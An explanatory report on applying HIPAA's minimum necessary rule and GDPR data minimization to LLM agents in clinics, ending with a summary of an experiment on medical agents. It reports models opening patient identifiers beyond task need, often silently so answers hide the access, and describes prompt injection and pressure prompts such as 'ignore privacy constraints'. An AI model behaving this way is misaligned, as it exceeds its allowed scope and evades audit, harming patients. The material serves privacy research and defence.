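# The minimum necessary data principle applied to the context of LLM agents

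## What enters an agent's context, and what minimum necessary means

The minimum necessary standard is part of the Privacy Rule, a US health privacy regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued in December 2000 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* describes the standard as a duty to take reasonable steps to limit the use and disclosure of patient information, and requests for it, to what the purpose requires. Data protection laws elsewhere, including the European Union's, contain a similar but broader principle called data minimization, which covers all personal data.

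HHS wrote the standard for people who open files and organizations that release them. An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, calling other programs and reading what they return. A clinic can use one to schedule appointments, and an insurer can use one to process claims. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agent privacy, explains that with a chatbot, a filter on the final answer could enforce privacy in one place. An agent can also expose data in the queries it writes, the results it retrieves, the notes it saves and the messages it passes to other software.

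### The information and organizations that the rule covers

Protected health information (PHI) is health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one. The legal definition, in eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* as it stood in July 2026, covers the provision of care and payment for it as well as diagnoses and test results. For example, a clinic's record that a named person will see a named oncologist on Thursday is PHI. The definition excludes some records, such as those a hospital keeps about its staff as their employer. Properly de-identified data also fall outside the rule. One accepted method of de-identification, according to Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier.

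The duty applies to covered entities: health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers that send health information electronically in connection with standard transactions such as claims. It also applies to their business associates, the contractors that create, receive, maintain or transmit PHI on a covered entity's behalf. A company that hosts the language model behind a clinic's agent is normally a business associate, because it handles patient records for the clinic. Its subcontractors are too if they handle the records. HIPAA usually doesn't cover lab results that a person pastes into a consumer chatbot, because the company running the chatbot usually isn't handling them for a covered entity.

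HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026. According to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026), HHS aimed to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their own information.

### How an agent's context is assembled

A language model produces its next output from the text in its context window and from nothing else it has seen that day. Engineers measure the length of that text in tokens, word fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model using tools in a loop. An ordinary program runs the loop:

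1. The program writes out the developer's instructions and a description of each tool the model may call, with the arguments each tool takes.
2. It adds the user's request. It may also add records that a search has already found, and notes that the agent saved during earlier tasks.
3. It sends all of this to the model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, such as a request for a patient's appointments.
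4. The program runs the call and adds both the call and its output to the text.
5. It sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model, and repeats until the model declares the task finished.

*MedAgentBench* (2025), a test environment for medical agents, gives the starting template for its agents. The template contains a short set of instructions, a list of functions, a slot for context and a slot for the question. The patient data arrive afterwards, through the agent loop.

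Each pass adds text because the model keeps no working state between calls. If the program dropped the appointment list after step 4, the model would have no record of it when choosing a new time. So the program resends everything, and no step in the basic loop checks whether an earlier result still matters. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, demonstrates the growth with a research agent that reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, all of which stay in the context on every turn after they are read.

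Developers can remove text from an agent's context. One method replaces old tool outputs with short placeholders. In the version He describes, it starts by default at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Another method, compaction, replaces the whole history with a summary, by default at 150,000 tokens. Both are meant to save space and preserve accuracy, since models recall details less reliably from very long contexts. They are limited as privacy measures because the model has already read whatever they delete, a summary can still include a diagnosis, and a short task never reaches either threshold.

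Anthropic generally advises developers to find the smallest set of useful tokens for the job, an aim that only partly overlaps with data minimization. A Social Security number takes up a handful of tokens, so an engineer trimming for length has no reason to remove it, and may instead cut first a long table of drug doses that identifies no patient.

### Moving an appointment

Suppose a clinic's receptionist types, "Move Rosa Lindt's follow-up with Dr. Amari to a morning next week." The agent needs the identities of the patient and clinician, the time window, the existing booking, including the length of the visit, and a list of open slots. If the clinic has two patients called Rosa Lindt, it also needs a date of birth to tell them apart.

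The data an agent receives depends on its tools. Most experimental healthcare agents work with FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records that the major record vendors support. The agents in *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) could write a narrow query that filtered records by code and date, but only with precise knowledge of the query language. A simpler retrieval tool fetched every record of a given type for the patient. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) shows a run in which the agent retrieves all of a patient's medication orders, then selects the one it needs. In an experiment in *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026), a single call to the identity tool returned ten kinds of identifier, including passport and Social Security numbers, regardless of which one the task required.

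The table gives rough figures for Rosa Lindt's appointment, assuming the agent looks up her identity, lists her bookings and opens her chart. The counts are illustrative, not measured.

| What enters the context | Tokens, roughly | Patient data the task needs, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 2,000 | none present |
| The receptionist's request | 30 | 30 |
| Notes recalled from earlier tasks | 300 | 0 |
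| Identity lookup, ten fields | 300 | 40 |
| All her appointments, past and future | 4,000 | 150 |
| Chart: diagnoses, medications, results, recent notes | 20,000 | 0 |
| Dr. Amari's open slots | 400 | none present |

On these figures, about 24,600 tokens of patient data enter the context, and the task needs 220 of them, under 1 percent. The whole context is around 27,000 tokens, far below the point where automatic clearing starts, so the chart stays in the window and is sent back to the model on every remaining turn, as it picks a slot, books it and writes the confirmation. If the calendar tool returned Dr. Amari's full schedule instead of the open slots, other patients' names would enter the context too.

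The chart in the example is also fairly small. The full patient record in *FHIR-AgentBench* averages about 3 million tokens, too long even for the larger context windows of 2025, and *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) cites an earlier project in which a single patient's record could run to 800,000 lines. Every designer therefore has to leave some data out, but size alone doesn't require them to choose according to what the task needs.

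### Five events behind the word "access"

Whether the agent accessed Rosa Lindt's chart depends on what "access" means. The HIPAA Security Rule, a companion to the Privacy Rule, defines it as the ability or means to read, write, modify or communicate data (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 164.302 Applicability*, 2013). This definition covers only the ability to do these things, groups reading with communicating, and expressly does not apply to the Privacy Rule. For an agent, it helps to separate five events, because each can happen without some of the others and each leads to a different harm.

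An agent working under the receptionist's login can reach the chart of every patient in the clinic, even before it opens any of them. This access becomes harmful when something misdirects the agent. For example, an attacker can plant instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Lahjouji and Colaco note that broad permissions then let one bad step lead to access far beyond the original request.

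The model reads data when the text enters its context window. From there, a diagnosis can influence an answer it has no bearing on, or end up in any later tool call. The final message to the receptionist may show none of this. Lee and colleagues use the term "silent access" for the retrieval of identifiers that never appear in the answer. A system can also be designed so that the agent reaches data the model doesn't read. For example, a program can search a database and give the model only one line of the result.

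The agent shares data when it puts them in a tool call, a web form or a message to another agent. To confirm the new appointment time, it might give a text-messaging company the reason for the visit along with the date. The company then holds a fact about Rosa Lindt that it did not need, and the clinic cannot take it back. This is common under ordinary instructions. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found unneeded private data in 81 to 88 percent of tool calls by three models, all now well behind the current ones.

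Data can be stored both in the agent's own memory and by the program that runs it. The agent may save a note that the patient prefers mornings and has been anxious since her diagnosis. The program may also keep a log. The framework in *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test of medical agents, records every model response, tool call and tool output for later analysis. An auditor would want such logs, but they also create another copy of the chart. Stored data can surface in a later task for a different user, or outlast the purpose that justified collecting them. Lahjouji and Colaco found that no control in their survey yet meets the duty to delete or revoke what an agent has written to memory.

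Finally, a developer may train a model on the data, for instance by using saved transcripts to improve the next version. A model can memorize parts of its training data, and someone who has never had a login at the clinic may later be able to extract them. Deleting the original record does not remove what the model has memorized, because the model's weights stay the same.

The Privacy Rule distinguishes use from disclosure. Use includes examining or analyzing information inside the organization that holds it, and disclosure includes releasing information outside that organization or giving an outsider access to it. If the clinic runs the model on its own computers, the model's reading of the chart looks like a use. If a vendor hosts the model, each pass of the loop also discloses the whole context to that vendor, even before the agent has deliberately sent anything.

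### Necessity and appropriate flow

Data minimization means collecting, using, sharing and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. In a 2025 talk, *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, Chaudhuri gives the example of an agent that should use your Social Security number to file your taxes but not to file your travel expenses. The more broadly the purpose is stated, the more data the principle allows. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) observe that companies tend to state broad purposes, such as improving their services, and see agents as a chance to limit data to what the user's authorized task needs.

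A piece of data passes that narrower test, task necessity, only if the task can't be done properly without it. Lee and colleagues apply the test to each tool call and say this is stricter than HIPAA, which exempts treatment and limits access by job role rather than by reviewing every request. A scheduler's role might justify opening the appointment book all day, but task necessity would still rule out Rosa Lindt's old bookings.

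The test is harder to apply than the example so far suggests. If the follow-up is a wound check that must happen within two weeks of surgery, the agent needs the deadline but not the surgeon's notes, and the receptionist's sentence doesn't mention a deadline. Kochar and colleagues call this a problem of semantic boundaries, because a request in plain language does not list the data it requires. They point to two more difficulties: information needed for one step stays in the context during steps that don't need it, and someone has to grant the agent its permissions before anyone knows exactly what the task will require.

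Under contextual integrity, another approach to privacy, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its social setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out this theory and describes each flow by five parameters. In the message confirming Rosa Lindt's new appointment time, she is the subject, the clinic, acting through its agent, is the sender, and the messaging company is the recipient. The information type is the date and place of a medical visit. The transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves, is that the company uses it only to deliver the message. Nissenbaum holds that a description is ambiguous if it leaves any of the five unspecified. For example, the same message would be a breach if the recipient were Lindt's employer.

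Nissenbaum explicitly rejects the idea that privacy is the same as minimization. A surgeon who sends a colleague the full history of a shared patient may send more than the colleague strictly needs without violating any norm of medicine. But the patient's employer should not learn even the date of a visit. An agent that follows the minimum necessary standard therefore still needs some account of who may receive what information.

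The theory's five parameters describe information passing from one party to another, which leaves a gap when it is applied to agents. Some of the events above involve no new party, such as when a clinic's own model reads a chart it did not need, or when the clinic trains that model on old transcripts. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has proposed adding a sixth parameter for use, partly because HIPAA refers to use so often, and says she is increasingly persuaded.

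So a duty to limit patient data to the minimum could apply at any of the five events. A limit on what the agent can reach protects the data at every later event, but someone has to set it before it is clear what data the task needs. A limit on what the agent sends can fit the actual message and recipient, but by then the model has read the chart. The choice also affects who can check that the limit held. A clinic can inspect its own permission settings and tool logs. Rosa Lindt sees only a text message with a new time in it, and possibly only the vendor knows whether her chart helped train the next model.

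## The HIPAA rule applied to an agent that handles an insurance claim

The minimum necessary standard sets different duties for uses, disclosures and requests. A clinic that deploys an agent therefore has to classify each of the agent's steps as one of these before it can tell what policy the step needs. An appeal against a denied insurance claim is a good test case because it involves all three and is not covered by the law's best-known exemption, which is for treatment.

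### What the standard requires

In Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 164.502(b) states the minimum necessary duty and its exemptions, and section 164.514(d) sets out how an organization meets the duty. In these provisions, "requesting" PHI means asking another covered entity or a business associate for it. When an agent queries its own clinic's record system, the clinic is using PHI, not requesting it, although a programmer would call the query a request.

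The rule requires reasonable effort, so a clinic doesn't break it just because a query returned one field too many, as long as the clinic took sensible steps to prevent that. HHS keeps the requirements flexible so that each organization can fit them to its own business and staff.

For uses of PHI, the clinic sets limits by job role and doesn't have to review each use. Its policies must identify the people or classes of people who need PHI for their work, the categories they need, and any conditions on their access. A policy might give receptionists access to the appointment book, and billing staff access to claims and supporting notes.

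The steps for disclosures and requests depend on whether they are routine. If a clinic sends the same kind of form to insurers every week, it can write a standard protocol that limits the form to the information needed for its purpose, and staff can follow it without reviewing each form. The clinic must write criteria in advance for non-routine disclosures and requests, and review each one against them.

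The rule also restricts the use, disclosure or request of an entire medical record. The clinic's policies must explicitly state when a purpose needs the whole record and justify that need. Once the clinic has documented this, it doesn't need a new justification each time, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary* FAQ.

The rule also lets an organization rely on some requesters' judgment of how much data they need. A clinic may accept that a request is limited to the minimum necessary if it comes from another covered entity, or from a researcher with documentation from a review board. It may do the same for a public official, or a professional on its own staff or at a business associate, who states that the request meets that standard. This reliance must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the clinic can always decide for itself.

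HHS lists six exemptions from the standard:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by a provider for treatment;
- disclosures to the patient whom the information concerns;
- uses and disclosures under the patient's own authorization;
- uses and disclosures that an organization must make to comply with HIPAA's Administrative Simplification Rules, which include standard formats for electronic claims;
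- disclosures to HHS when the Privacy Rule requires them for enforcement;
- uses and disclosures that another law requires.

The exemption for standard formats matters most to an agent that handles claims. HHS applies it to every data element that a transaction standard requires, whether always or only in certain situations. If the claim format requires a date of birth, the clinic fills it in without asking whether this insurer needs it. The exemption doesn't cover optional fields, so an agent that fills in every field it has data for can produce a valid form and still violate the minimum necessary standard.

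### What the treatment exemption covers

HIPAA's treatment exemption from the minimum necessary rule is narrower than people often say. It covers disclosures to a provider and requests by a provider, but not uses.

Suppose a surgeon at another hospital asks for Rosa Lindt's records before operating on her. Her clinic may send the whole chart without considering which parts the surgeon needs. When Dr. Amari opens the same chart inside the clinic, HIPAA treats that as a use, and the clinic's role policy governs it. HHS gives the example of a hospital whose policy lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed. Dr. Amari may see as much as the surgeon, but only because the clinic's policy allows it and explains why.

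A hospital therefore can't cite the exemption to justify letting its own agent read every chart in full. It needs a policy that identifies which kinds of agent need the entire record and for what work. Full access is easy to justify for an agent that summarizes a patient's history before surgery, since the surgeon may need to know about an old allergy or a forgotten blood clot, but much harder to justify for an agent that books the operating room.

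The exemption also depends on the purpose and on who receives the data. The standard applies when a provider asks another provider for records to get a bill paid, because the purpose is payment rather than treatment. It also applies when a provider sends records to an insurer, which pays for care but doesn't treat anyone.

Suppose a doctor's agent sends a patient's chart to a language model hosted by a vendor while planning the patient's treatment. The vendor doesn't treat anyone, so on the wording of the rule this is a disclosure to a business associate, and the exemption for treatment disclosures to providers doesn't cover it. The hospital might argue that the data have in effect stayed inside the hospital because the vendor is only acting on its behalf. But then the step looks like a use, which the exemption doesn't cover either. Either way, the hospital needs a policy for what goes into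 the prompt.

### Appealing a denied claim

Suppose Rosa Lindt's insurer refuses to pay for an MRI of her lower back because the claim contained no evidence that she had first tried six weeks of physical therapy. The clinic's billing manager asks an agent to draft an appeal. The Privacy Rule's definition of payment includes reviews of medical necessity and a provider's efforts to obtain reimbursement, so the appeal counts as payment and the treatment exemption doesn't apply.

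The appeal needs the denial letter, the insurer's coverage criteria, the order for the scan, the clinic's notes about the patient's back, and proof that she attended therapy. It doesn't need her psychiatric history, her fertility treatment or the passport number in her registration record. She had the therapy at a separate practice, so the proof isn't in the clinic's chart and the agent has to ask for it.

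The table applies the rule's definitions to each step. The classifications are an interpretation, not official rulings.

| Step | Legal category | Policy the clinic would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reads the denial letter and queries the chart | Use | A role policy that opens only the order, notes and results about the denied service, within a set period |
| The program sends the context to the vendor's model | Disclosure to a business associate, or a use if the clinic runs the model itself | A business associate contract, and a standard protocol for what prompts may contain; a role policy if the clinic runs the model |
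| The agent asks the therapy practice for proof of attendance | Request | A standard protocol if the clinic often asks for this, otherwise criteria and individual review |
| The agent looks up the claim in the insurer's system | Disclosure of the identifiers it sends, and request for the patient data it asks for | A standard protocol that fixes both |
| The agent uploads the letter and supporting records | Disclosure | A standard protocol listing the attachments for each common reason for denial, and individual review of anything else |
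| The agent saves a note for later tasks | Use, and also a disclosure if the vendor stores the note | A role policy on what notes may contain and which later tasks may read them |

If the policy says that appeals staff may see "clinical records for billing purposes", the agent can query the chart for the patient's fertility records without breaking it. A better, more specific policy would limit the agent to records relevant to the denied service, so for an appeal about a back scan it could open only the notes on her back. The agent's tools also have to match the policy. If the only chart tool returns the whole chart, the clinic is using the entire record for every appeal and must be able to justify that in writing.

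The clinic can disclose less to the model's vendor without weakening the appeal. The model can draft the argument about therapy without Rosa Lindt's name or member number, and an ordinary program can then insert both into the finished letter. HHS explains that the clinic's contract with the vendor may not authorize the vendor to use or pass on the data in ways that would violate the Privacy Rule if the clinic did the same. Section 164.502(b) also directly requires the vendor to limit what it uses.

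The request to the therapy practice shows a weakness in the provision on reliance. The agent could ask for the dates of Lindt's sessions, or it could ask for "all records for this patient", which is easier to write and less likely to miss something. Because the clinic is also a covered entity, the practice may rely on the clinic's judgment and send everything. That arrangement made sense when a person at the clinic had thought about what to ask for. If one agent writes the request and another answers it, each organization may be relying on a judgment that nobody made. The practice's best protection is the requirement that its reliance be reasonable, which is hard to meet if it knows that the clinic's software always asks for everything.

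Reliance also works in the insurer's favor. Suppose the insurer says it will reconsider only if it receives the complete chart. Because the insurer is a covered entity, the clinic may accept that the chart is the minimum necessary, if doing so is reasonable. But the dispute is over six weeks of therapy, and it is difficult to see why the insurer would need the patient's fertility records. A billing manager might notice this and object, while an agent instructed to win the appeal has a reason to comply, since extra records may help and sending them has no downside for the agent. In its protocol, the clinic could require the agent to pass any request for a complete chart to a person.

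The format of the upload affects which rules apply. Hall Render's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments and Electronic Signatures* (2026), a law firm alert, describes national standards that HHS published in March 2026 for sending the clinical documents that support claims. If an appeal is sent in a format set by these standards, the exemption for standard transactions should cover the elements that the format requires. It might not cover the agent's choice to attach ten visit notes when two would be enough.

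The saved note needs attention because the agent's next task may have a different purpose. The note "This insurer accepts attendance sheets as proof of therapy" will help with future appeals and contains no patient information. The note "Rosa Lindt, back pain, MRI denied, history of depression" will help much less, and it puts her diagnosis into the context of whatever the agent does next. A clinic could reasonably allow the first kind of note and forbid the second. The minimum necessary standard doesn't set a date for deleting either, but it would apply again when the agent recalled one, because that would be a new use.

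### Whether each query needs its own review

HHS wrote its guidance on the minimum necessary standard in December 2002, revised it in April 2003 and last reviewed it in July 2013. The guidance doesn't mention AI, and its text supports two quite different readings of what a clinic must do when an agent chooses its own queries.

On one interpretation, the "role reading", the agent is another class of user. The clinic adds an "appeals agent" entry to its policy, lists which categories of PHI the agent may see and under what conditions, and does not review individual calls.

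There are good reasons not to require more supervision of an agent than of a clerk under the HIPAA rule. A billing clerk working on Rosa Lindt's appeal already chooses which notes to read. The rule limits the categories of notes the clerk may use but doesn't require anyone to approve each choice. Appeals are also recurring work. Two appeals over missing physical therapy need the same kinds of document, even if the agent words its queries differently each time, so a standard protocol can cover both. Software is also easier to hold to a role in one respect, because it can block access to the psychiatric notes every time, while a curious clerk with the same permissions may look.

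Under the review reading, the queries an agent composes itself are non-routine requests, and each needs individual review. A standard protocol can replace that review only because someone has already decided what each type of request will contain. HHS says the protocol must limit the data to the minimum for that type. If the model decides at each step what to ask for, nobody has made that decision in advance. Grouping the queries as "appeal requests" because they share a purpose doesn't limit the data requested.

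Supporters of this reading can also question the comparison with a clerk. The billing manager may have access to every chart in the clinic, because nobody can predict which patients' claims an insurer will deny. But Lindt's privacy also depends on the manager being trained, fearing discipline, and having time to open only a few charts a day. An agent working under the manager's login has the same permissions without those restraints. The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Li and Xu give some reason for concern about such agents.

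The review reading doesn't necessarily require a person to check every request, because the rule doesn't specify who must do the reviewing. A program that compares each request with written criteria, and passes only the doubtful ones to a person, could arguably count as individual review. This weakens the usual objection to the reading, which is that review would take too much staff time. In a made-up but plausible case, a clinic files 40 appeals a week with an agent that makes 30 tool calls in each. If a person spent one minute on each of the 1,200 calls, the reviews would take 20 hours a week, and the clinic might do better to have that person write the appeals.

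A more serious problem is that the review reading doesn't apply to most of what the agent does. Queries to the clinic's own chart are uses, and HHS says explicitly that uses don't need case-by-case review. The reading can apply only to steps that involve another organization. If 4 of the 30 calls in each appeal go to the therapy practice or the insurer, the clinic has 160 calls to review each week, which would take a person under three hours.

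But this narrower scope depends on where the model runs. When a vendor hosts it, the prompts disclose the result of every chart query to the vendor, so their contents depend on what the agent selects from the chart. A supporter of the review reading can argue that these prompts are non-routine for the same reason as the outside requests. The clinic can reply that the prompts are routine because it sends them to the same vendor, under the same contract and for the same purpose, hundreds of times a day.

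The role reading also has a gap, because section 164.514(d) requires an organization to identify the persons in its workforce who need access, and software is not a person. The clinic can treat the agent as a tool of the billing manager, whose role the policy already covers, but that gives the agent her full access, which is too much. Or it can write a separate, narrower entry for the agent. The text doesn't provide for such an entry but doesn't seem to forbid one, and it would serve the purpose of the standard better.

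On balance, the text favors the role reading for chart queries. For requests and disclosures to other organizations, the answer should depend on how the clinic has built the agent's tools. Suppose the tool for contacting therapy practices takes a patient and a date range and always asks only for session dates. The clinic has then decided the contents in advance, so the request is routine even though the agent chose when to make it. If the tool instead sends any message the model writes, it is hard to say what the standard protocol is, and the review reading is more convincing. A clinic that wants to avoid reviewing individual requests therefore has a legal reason to give its agent narrow tools.

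### The amendments of November 2026

HHS published its amendments to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). They take effect on January 19, 2027, and organizations have until July 19, 2027 to comply. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, HHS reasoned that some existing privacy standards may slow the move to value-based care, in which insurers base payment more on patients' health outcomes than on the number of services.

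The amendments expand the range of recipients to whom an agent might properly send patient data. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, highlights a new permission at section 164.506(c)(6) that lets covered entities disclose PHI to social services agencies, community organizations and providers of home-based services without the patient's authorization, to coordinate an individual's care. Gayed's example is a diabetic patient who misses appointments because of a housing problem, and whose insurer needs to talk to the housing agency.

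An agent could take on that task, but it could easily send too much. The housing agency may need to know that the patient must live near a clinic or needs a refrigerator for her insulin, but it doesn't need her blood test results. Since a housing agency isn't a health care provider, the treatment exemption doesn't cover what the agent sends it. Mistakes are also more serious with recipients of this kind, because many of them are not covered entities and HIPAA may place no limits on what they do with the data afterwards.

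The amendments HHS proposed in January 2021 included a new exception to the minimum necessary standard. According to NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, the exception would cover disclosures to health plans for coordinating an individual patient's care and managing their case, but not for work on whole populations. Rosa Lindt's appeal concerns payment, so such an exception would not cover it even though the recipient is a health plan.

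The amendments also make it easier for patients to move their own records. Organizations must answer a patient's request for records within 15 calendar days, down from 30, with one possible extension (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). Patients who get electronic records through a portal or a personal health app pay nothing, according to Gayed. The amended rule defines a personal health application as a consumer's app that no covered entity or business associate manages. The rule separates apps that mainly serve the individual from products that act for a health care organization (Health Data Management, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*, 2026).

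That distinction determines whether the minimum necessary standard applies. Suppose Rosa Lindt gets tired of waiting for the clinic and writes the appeal herself, using an AI agent in a consumer health app. She asks for her records, and the clinic releases the whole chart. The standard doesn't limit what the clinic releases, because she requested the records herself. Once the chart is in the app, HIPAA no longer governs it. The Federal Trade Commission requires many such apps to report breaches, and some states have their own health privacy laws, but the app company has no HIPAA duty to limit what its agent reads, keeps or sends to the insurer.

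The clinic's agent and the app's agent might write the same letter, using the same model from the same vendor. But the clinic must have a policy for each step in the table, while Lindt's protection when she uses the app comes mostly from its terms of service and her own settings. There is a fair argument for this difference, since the records are about her and she chose to share them. Still, she has given a technology company her entire medical history to prove six weeks of physical therapy. If her agent then attaches the whole chart to the appeal, the insurer also gets the fertility records that the clinic would have been right to withhold, although the insurer is a covered entity and must limit its own later uses of them.

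### The European principle

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a shorter and broader rule than HIPAA's. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Processing includes collecting, consulting, storing and disclosing data, so one test covers every row of the table above. When an EU clinic's agent queries a patient's chart, the principle applies whether the query is a use or a request.

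Article 5 of the GDPR also has no exemption for treatment. Article 9 generally forbids processing health data but makes exceptions, including one for medical care, and Article 5 still applies to data processed under them. A Dutch hospital that sends records to a surgeon elsewhere therefore has to consider whether the surgeon needs all of them, while HIPAA doesn't require this of a US hospital. The difference in practice is probably smaller than this suggests, because treatment requires a lot of information and Article 5 also requires the data to be "adequate". A hospital that withheld a patient's drug allergy to minimize data would violate that requirement.

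For the appeal, the GDPR is stricter in several ways. It has no general provision that lets the therapy practice rely on the clinic's judgment about what is necessary, so the practice has to justify what it sends. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long an organization may keep data in a form that identifies people, so keeping the agent's note about Rosa Lindt after the appeal ended would require a reason. Article 25 requires organizations to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which covers how much they collect, how long they store it and who can access it. A chart tool that returns everything unless the agent asks for less is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

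HIPAA, however, gives more detailed instructions than the GDPR. A US clinic must write a role policy, a protocol for routine disclosures and a justification for using whole records. The GDPR mostly lets organizations choose their own measures, but they must be able to show that those measures work. Its data minimization principle applies to each of the agent's queries, including internal ones that fall outside the reading of HIPAA that requires individual review, but that doesn't mean someone must approve each query. A tool that can return only therapy dates is the kind of technical measure that Article 25 calls for.

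A broadly stated purpose weakens the European test too. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office enforces a British version of the GDPR with the same principle. The risks listed in its January 2026 report on agentic AI include organizations setting purposes too broadly so as to allow open-ended tasks, and agents processing more personal information than their instructions require. If a clinic deploys an agent "to assist the billing office", almost any record could be relevant. If the stated purpose is instead to contest denials for lack of prior therapy, the clinic can say which records the agent needs, and someone else can check whether it opened any others.

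## An experiment on medical agents that open identifiers they do not need

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published an experiment on whether medical agents follow a clinic's policy. They asked agents clinical questions that a doctor could answer without knowing who the patient was, gave them a tool that returned names, passport numbers and other identifiers, and recorded which agents used it. Three of the five models opened identifiers they didn't need, often when the user claimed that someone had approved it but seldom when the user only asked the question.

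### How the experiment worked

The researchers created 100 synthetic patients with Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories. They replaced each patient's direct identifiers with canaries (invented names, phone numbers and record numbers in the usual formats). Only one of the agent's three tools returned canaries, so if a patient's invented passport number appeared in an answer, the agent must have called that tool.

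This identity tool returned ten identifiers on every call. Its description warned that access was restricted and listed the purposes that justified a call, such as contacting a patient or matching records. The other two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results, with identifiers and dates removed.

Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging chronic kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, assessing cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four needed them because the agent had to verify contact details, confirm a date of birth, look up a medical record number or verify insurance membership.

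The researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, across four boundary levels:

- a gather-everything prompt, which pushed the agent to collect all available information with every tool;
- a plain prompt, which described a diagnostic assistant and set no limit on access;
- a short instruction not to access directly identifying PHI unless strictly necessary;
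- a written policy, informed by the HIPAA standard, that designated the identity tool as restricted.

Lee and colleagues also varied the user's message. In the simplest version, the user only stated the task. In the other six, the user posed as a senior medical auditor, demanded output in the FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull up the full chart first, or claimed that a revised protocol had approved every tool call. They call all seven versions "attack frames", although any doctor might ask for the full chart first.

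The researchers ran the five clinical tasks with 100 patients, seven frames and four boundary levels, for a total of 14,000 trials. The four identifier tasks added 8,000 trials. For these, the researchers left out two frames, ignoring privacy and claiming approval, because they make sense only when access is unjustified. They ran all 22,000 trials with five wordings each on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, and with one wording each on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They ran these 17 sets, 374,000 trials in all, in May and June 2026.

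Each trial had two phases. In the first, the model read the prompt and the user's message and chose which tools to call, and a server returned the data. In the second, the model received the data and wrote its answer, but could make no more calls. The researchers therefore had separate records of what the agent fetched and what it revealed.

### Measuring silent access

A trial of a clinical task could end in three ways. The agent might never call the identity tool. It might call the tool and repeat a canary in its answer, which is a visible leak. Or it might call the tool and leave every canary out, which is silent access. If N is the number of trials, V the number with a visible leak and S the number with silent access, then:

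- tool invocation rate = (S + V) / N, the share of trials with a needless lookup;
- silent access rate = S / N, the share of trials with a needless lookup that the answer doesn't reveal;
- audit gap = S / (S + V), the share of needless lookups that a reviewer would miss by reading only the answers.

Suppose an agent makes needless lookups in 40 of 500 trials, and its answers contain no identifiers in 30 of those 40. Its tool invocation rate is 8 percent, its silent access rate is 6 percent and its audit gap is 75 percent.

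A low silent access rate can be misleading. If a second agent also makes 40 needless lookups but repeats identifiers in 35 of its answers, its silent access rate is only 1 percent, even though it read just as much and revealed more. Something similar happened under the gather-everything prompt, where one model made needless lookups in 96.9 percent of trials but no model's silent access rate exceeded 29.4 percent. So at least two-thirds of that model's answers contained identifiers the task didn't need.

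The researchers' program searched answers for the canaries and for predefined fragments of them. It could miss a paraphrase, such as "born in the spring of 1961", and count the access as silent, so the silent access rate is an upper bound. The program would also count an answer that names a patient to her own doctor as a visible leak, though few people would object to such an answer.

Other evidence suggests that the audit gap isn't limited to this setup. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as assistants to one fictional user, with access to her email, calendar, contacts and files. A privacy violation occurred somewhere in the process in 82 to 94 percent of scenarios, but appeared in only 24 to 40 percent of final outputs. Many violations arose because an email or calendar tool returned more than the task required, as Lee and colleagues' identity tool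 does by design.

An agent can later reveal data that it left out of its answer. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,182 tasks, then switched off the tools and asked each model a follow-up question about something sensitive. In about 16 percent of tasks, GPT-5.1 had read sensitive data it didn't need and kept them out of its answer. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, it revealed the sensitive fact when asked the follow-up question. The test can't prove that each disclosure came from the earlier reading, but it gives a reason to care about access that the first answer doesn't show.

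### What the five models did

The table covers the clinical tasks, where every identity lookup was unnecessary. The first three columns of figures combine results from the plain prompt, the short instruction and the written policy. The audit gaps and the combined figures for GPT-5.5 are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Audit gap | Silent access rate, written policy only |
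| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 43% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 52% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 52% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | none to measure | 0% |

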